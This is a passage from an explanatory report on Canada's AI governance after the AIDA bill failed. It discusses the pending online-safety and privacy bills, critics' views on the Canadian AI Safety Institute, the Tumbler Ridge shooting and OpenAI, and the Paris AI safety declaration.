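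Neither bill appears to give the institute a role. The Commission would issue its own guidelines and research online safety itself. It could presumably ask the institute for advice on testing chatbots, and it might open an investigation in response to the institute's findings. That would restore part of the link between research and enforcement that disappeared with AIDA, but only for harms within the Commission's remit.

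Neither bill was law in early December 2026. C-34 was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the government for leaving dozens of important issues in the bill to future regulations. Critics had made a similar complaint about AIDA. Miller testified in late November, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026).

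C-36 appears to be further behind. Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) showed a first reading on 15 June and no debate by late August. The privacy bill also depends on C-34, the online safety bill, for its regulator, so a delay to C-34 could hold it up too. Florian Martin-Bariteau, another law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Osman that the government would need at least 18 months to set up the regulator once C-34 passed. Even if Parliament had passed C-34 in December 2026, enforcement could not have begun before about June 2028.

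### How far the approach is "grounded in law"

The strategy calls for a "safety-first approach grounded in law", and the government can defend that description. C-34 and C-36 would be binding. The maximum penalties in C-36 match AIDA's, and those in C-34 are only slightly lower. Targeted bills may also be easier to write clearly than a single act for every use of AI. Existing laws also already apply to AI. The June 2026 briefing lists privacy, copyright, criminal, and food and drug law. Mark Schaan, an ISED associate deputy minister, made the same argument to a committee, according to openparliament.ca, citing financial and transport laws among others.

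Relying on existing law is a problem because the same department thought those laws insufficient in 2022, when it proposed AIDA. The government has not explained why the department's argument for duties that apply before anyone complains no longer holds.

The government's case for C-34 also fits poorly with its continued reliance on the voluntary code. Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill partly on the ground that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. If so, it is hard to see why voluntary action should be enough for developers of advanced AI, especially since most of the largest have not signed the code.

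The claim that the institute has become a substitute for a law by default is therefore stronger for the advanced models it was set up to study than for chatbots and personal data, where binding rules are at least before Parliament. C-34 deals with content that chatbot users may encounter, and would probably not cover a model that a company sells to other businesses, or an AI agent that someone uses to break into a hospital's network. In the strategy, the government promises to "proactively work with frontier AI companies" on cyber and national security threats, and to fund more evaluations by the institute, but a developer could still decline to take part in either.

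## What commentators said about an institute without a binding law

Most commentators wrote about the missing law and did not mention the institute. The few who mentioned it generally approved, so the dispute was mainly over whether Canada also needed a general AI act.

### Research money and enforceable duties

Even before the institute existed, critics complained that spending cannot replace rules. After Trudeau announced his C$2.4 billion AI package in April 2024, researchers writing in The Conversation noted that only 4% of it would go to AI's social impacts. They listed "vague existential risks" among those impacts, alongside help for displaced workers and "a paltry amount" for the AI and Data Commissioner. They did not name the institute, but "vague existential risks" presumably referred to it. Its C$50 million was about 2% of the package.

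The researchers concluded that the money would not solve the problems of regulating AI. They called for AIDA to be split from Bill C-27 and redrafted after public consultation, rather than passed as it stood. Their register listed 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies, but departments had published only 18 impact assessments under a 2019 Treasury Board directive. The directive does not cover every use of AI, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a binding rule also needs someone to enforce it.

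Critics of the June 2026 strategy made a similar case, again without discussing the institute. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), Attard-Frost, by then at the University of Alberta, wrote that market forces and "closed-door deals with US tech titans" would decide how well the strategy protected Canadians. She also objected that the government would have no statutory duty to publish its audits and evaluations. This objection applies to the institute, which is to get new money for "transparent evaluations" that no law would require the government to release, even if the findings were embarrassing.

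In January 2025, Attard-Frost described AIDA as a bill that many would remember as ineffective and undemocratic. In June 2026 she still saw many flaws in it, but credited it with clear requirements for companies and mandates for public disclosure. Maroussia Lévesque, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School and a former Global Affairs Canada analyst, told The Walrus that the government "took the wrong lesson" from AIDA's failure. She thought the government should have consulted properly and then written comprehensive obligations.

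Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian SHIELD Institute think tank, compared AI to flying. She is not an aviation expert, but she trusts a plane because it is regulated and takes her where it is supposed to. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wrote in *CIPPIC's Initial Analysis of Canada's AI Strategy* that "Trust requires law". The clinic welcomed the strategy's investments but wanted enforceable rights and remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

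The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive think tank, is the only one of these critics to discuss the institute by name. In its *Alternative Federal Budget 2026*, it describes the institute as funding important research "that may eventually lead to better legislation". The Centre wants a new version of AIDA that would require independent third parties to validate any AI tool offered to the public and let the government pause or withdraw tools that proved harmful. It also proposes spending C$20 million on a royal commission on AI that would report within a year.

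The Centre's view of the institute is reasonable, but research leads to legislation only if a government wants to legislate, and the 2026 strategy plans no general AI act. Two other texts from the Centre, which concern only the missing law, are more pessimistic. An op-ed, *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*, calls for binding law and for an official like AIDA's Commissioner who could investigate before anyone complained. *Magnifica Technologia*, the Centre's response to the strategy, notes that Canada, unlike the European Union, has no list of prohibited AI uses and no high-risk categories.

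Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* gives the best answer to these critics. It argues that whether a country has a comprehensive statute is a poor guide to how it governs AI. The United States has no such statute, but Washington used export controls to make Anthropic block foreign users from its Mythos model. Just Security prefers Canada's approach because it sees in Canada the beginnings of a system in which law also constrains the government. Its main example is the Treasury Board directive, which requires federal departments to give notice and reasons when they automate decisions about people.

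This answer works better for government than for companies, as Just Security largely concedes. The directive does not apply to the private sector. The article finds no clear oversight authority there and expects voluntary commitments to weaken as commercial pressure grows. Its only remark on the institute is that it "nods toward advanced-AI risk" within a strategy mostly about trust and adoption. The American example is also little help to Canada because Canada has much less leverage over developers based in California.

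### Whether Canada is alone in the G7

Nachez, in *AI for Everyone*, attributed a stronger claim to the Centre, that Canada is the only G7 country without a binding federal framework specific to AI. The claim does not appear in the Centre's op-ed or its response to the strategy. The Centre's July 2026 report, *Think twice*, instead places Canada behind the United States, China and the European Union on AI governance. But it also says that American states are acting "in the absence of federal guardrails", so it is hard to see how Canada trails the US at the federal level.

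The G7 claim is wrong. Just Security notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and that Japan's 2025 AI act contains no prohibitions or penalties. Britain does not appear to have a general AI law either, and its institute still needs developers' consent to test new models. The EU's AI Act binds France, Germany and Italy. Canada is therefore one of four G7 members that seem to lack a general AI law with penalties.

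A narrower criticism would be fairer. Several countries without a general AI act have other ways to put pressure on developers, as the United States does with export controls and state laws. Canada has some provincial rules. Since January 2026, for example, Ontario has required employers to disclose when they use AI to screen job applicants. This tells applicants that software was involved, but disclosure alone does not make employers test the software for bias.

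### Coordinating the rules that already exist

Some commentators thought a general AI act was the wrong priority. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Stevenson and da Mota called the bill's death a useful pause. They argued that companies will follow European rules to reach 450 million consumers, but that Canada's market is too small to have that effect. Another set of rules would mainly add costs for Canadian technology firms, 85% of which have fewer than ten employees.

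Stevenson and da Mota would rather connect other countries' existing rules. Governments could agree to accept each other's assessments, use common documentation, or let a company test one system against several countries' rules at once. Canada would still legislate for its particular needs, such as online harms, Indigenous data rights, French-language obligations and banking. They do not mention the institute, although da Mota had written about its launch. The institute's work with foreign partners on testing methods would be an obvious place to start.

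Mutual recognition may be harder without a Canadian law than Stevenson and da Mota suggest. Ottawa cannot accept a European assessment in place of a Canadian one if it does not require an assessment at all. Europe could accept Canadian assessments only if a Canadian body carried them out to a standard that European regulators trusted. The argument about small firms is also weaker for advanced models, since most of their developers are large and foreign. Stevenson and da Mota also describe the EU's AI Act as fully in force, but Just Security reports that the EU has begun to delay parts of it.

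Brent Arnold, a partner at INQ Law and chair of the Canadian Internet Society, said in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* that "regulating AI through a series of laws dealing with adjacent issues won't work." He expected companies to face conflicting laws and separate safety assessments for different platforms. He thought the government might try again with an AI bill. He did not mention the institute.

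Arnold and the CIGI writers were both concerned about compliance costs, but he was worried about conflicting requirements within Canada and they were worried about differences between countries. A general act could reduce the conflicts within Canada but increase the differences between countries, unless its requirements closely followed those of a major trading partner. Aligning with the EU, as CIPPIC called for, would be one way to do that, though it would also bring some of the EU's compliance burden to Canada.

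Three months before the strategy was published, the law firm Osler proposed a compromise in *Finding the balance* (2026). Canada would enforce existing laws first and leave most AI oversight to sector regulators such as Health Canada and Transport Canada. Parliament would also pass a "backstop" law that could prohibit certain uses of AI and let the government add duties as new harms appeared. This law would be flexible, but it would leave much of the detail to later regulations, which Arnold called the main complaint about AIDA. Osler's paper does not discuss the institute either.

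Two University of Ottawa law professors criticized the strategy, in comments that did not concern the institute. Teresa Scassa thought the government planned too little regulation of AI risk, and told National Magazine that of Solomon's "light, tight and right" regulation, it had achieved only "light". Michael Geist objected to the quality of the digital laws the government did plan. In a Globe and Mail article that the magazine quotes, he accused Ottawa of "digital self-sabotage" through badly designed policies that would discourage the adoption it wanted.

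### The case for the institute itself

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), two researchers at CIGI, published the fullest discussion of the institute a month after its launch. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, they called the institute "an essential building block" for Canada. They wanted it to concentrate on the most severe global risks, such as people misusing advanced AI or losing control of it, because no country can deal with those alone. They thought this would protect Canadians and give Canada more influence in international negotiations.

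Da Mota and Cass-Beggs also wanted some of the institute's research to cover governance, including who should decide when a company may develop a system with dangerous capabilities and how governments should respond together to an AI emergency. An institute with access to lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers could sensibly study these questions, but its research would not give anyone the authority to make the decisions. They wrote before AIDA died and did not discuss the bill, so their article is not a defence of having an institute without a binding law.

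The researchers in The Conversation would probably have objected to this focus, since they thought Ottawa was already neglecting AI's "current and tangible impacts". Their objection became stronger after AIDA died, because without it there was no regulator for everyday systems such as hiring software. If the institute concentrated on catastrophic risks, everyday harms would get even less federal attention. In practice the institute has done some work on both, as its projects on dialect bias and AI-generated evidence show.

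Concern about catastrophic risk can also be a reason to want binding rules. Just Security compares advanced AI to dangerous pathogens, which researchers handle in secure laboratories that follow World Health Organization standards. Governments have implemented those standards through a mix of law and guidance. On this model, the institute could help write safety standards for AI laboratories.

Arai (2025) took a more hopeful view in *What's Next After AIDA?*, written for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute a month after the bill died. She named CAISI as the latest in a series of Canadian measures that began with the 2017 national AI strategy, but did not claim that it could replace the bill. She called AIDA among the most significant of those measures, but argued that federal legislation was only one part of AI governance, and pointed to Ontario's Bill 194, Treasury Board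 rules and sector regulators.

Later critics were less confident that provinces and sectors could fill the gap. Attard-Frost warned in June 2026 that their separate policies would fragment the rules further. The Centre's *Think twice* shows how uneven these policies are: Quebec requires transparency about AI in workplaces, for example, while Alberta has exempted data-centre proposals from provincial impact assessments.

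In January 2025, without mentioning the institute, Attard-Frost proposed that Canadians organise through workplaces, professions and communities instead of waiting for Ottawa. She noted that American screenwriters and actors had won rules on AI after their 2023 strikes, and that the Canadian Bar Association, Manitoba's college of physicians and an Ontario teachers' union had written their own rules or guidelines.

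Such rules can have more force than anything the institute publishes, because an employer must honour a collective agreement and a professional college can discipline its members. But their reach is limited. A rejected job applicant has no union at the company that turned her down, and a medical college cannot demand a developer's test results.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Much of the 2026 debate about AI law concerned a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. It later emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*. Victims' families sued the company, alleging that it could and should have prevented the shooting. The public debated whether a developer that finds signs of violence in a user's conversations should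 have to report them.

Federal officials consulted with OpenAI, which then changed some of its internal practices. BetaKit reported that by early June the case had not changed Canadian policy. The talks show that Ottawa could influence a foreign developer without a law, at least under intense public pressure. They also left the government relying on OpenAI to keep its new practices once that pressure eased.

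BetaKit's account does not mention the institute. The institute could have advised ministers on whether OpenAI's changes were adequate, but only using what the company chose to show it.

AIDA probably would not have prevented the shooting. Its main rules would probably not have taken effect in time, and the amended bill did not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. If it had been in force, it might have made OpenAI investigate its safeguards after the shooting. The case therefore supports some kind of binding duty more than reviving AIDA.

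Bill C-34 addresses the problem more directly through its planned guidelines on when to contact the police, but the threshold is difficult to set. Osler warned in March that broad reporting duties could lead companies to monitor more of their users' conversations and weaken privacy. It also argued that online safety and AI regulation deal with different risks. A narrow duty covering credible threats to life would address much of the privacy concern, but it might miss cases where a company sees disturbing behaviour without a clear plan or target.

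### The Paris declaration

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), Canada was one of 20 countries that called for stronger AI oversight at the United Nations in September 2026, while the United States rejected any push to regulate. Bengio, an early supporter of the institute, addressed the Security Council that week.

On 9 November Canada signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero, also signed. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

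Some of this could help the institute. The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them, which would be a clear improvement on the institute's thin publication record. According to Nichols, the companies also promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong.

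CeSIA, a French AI safety group, quickly objected that the declaration lacked teeth, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* raised the same doubt and cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting as evidence about voluntary standards: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". The comparison is imperfect, because the declaration deals mainly with models' capabilities and failures, whereas the Tumbler Ridge dispute was about one user. But in both cases the public depends on a company to act on what it finds.

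Nichols noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. The EU's AI Act provides legal powers for such oversight in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but Canada has no authority with comparable powers over advanced models. Even if the Canadian government endorsed a standard, no AI law would let it order Cohere or OpenAI to follow it.
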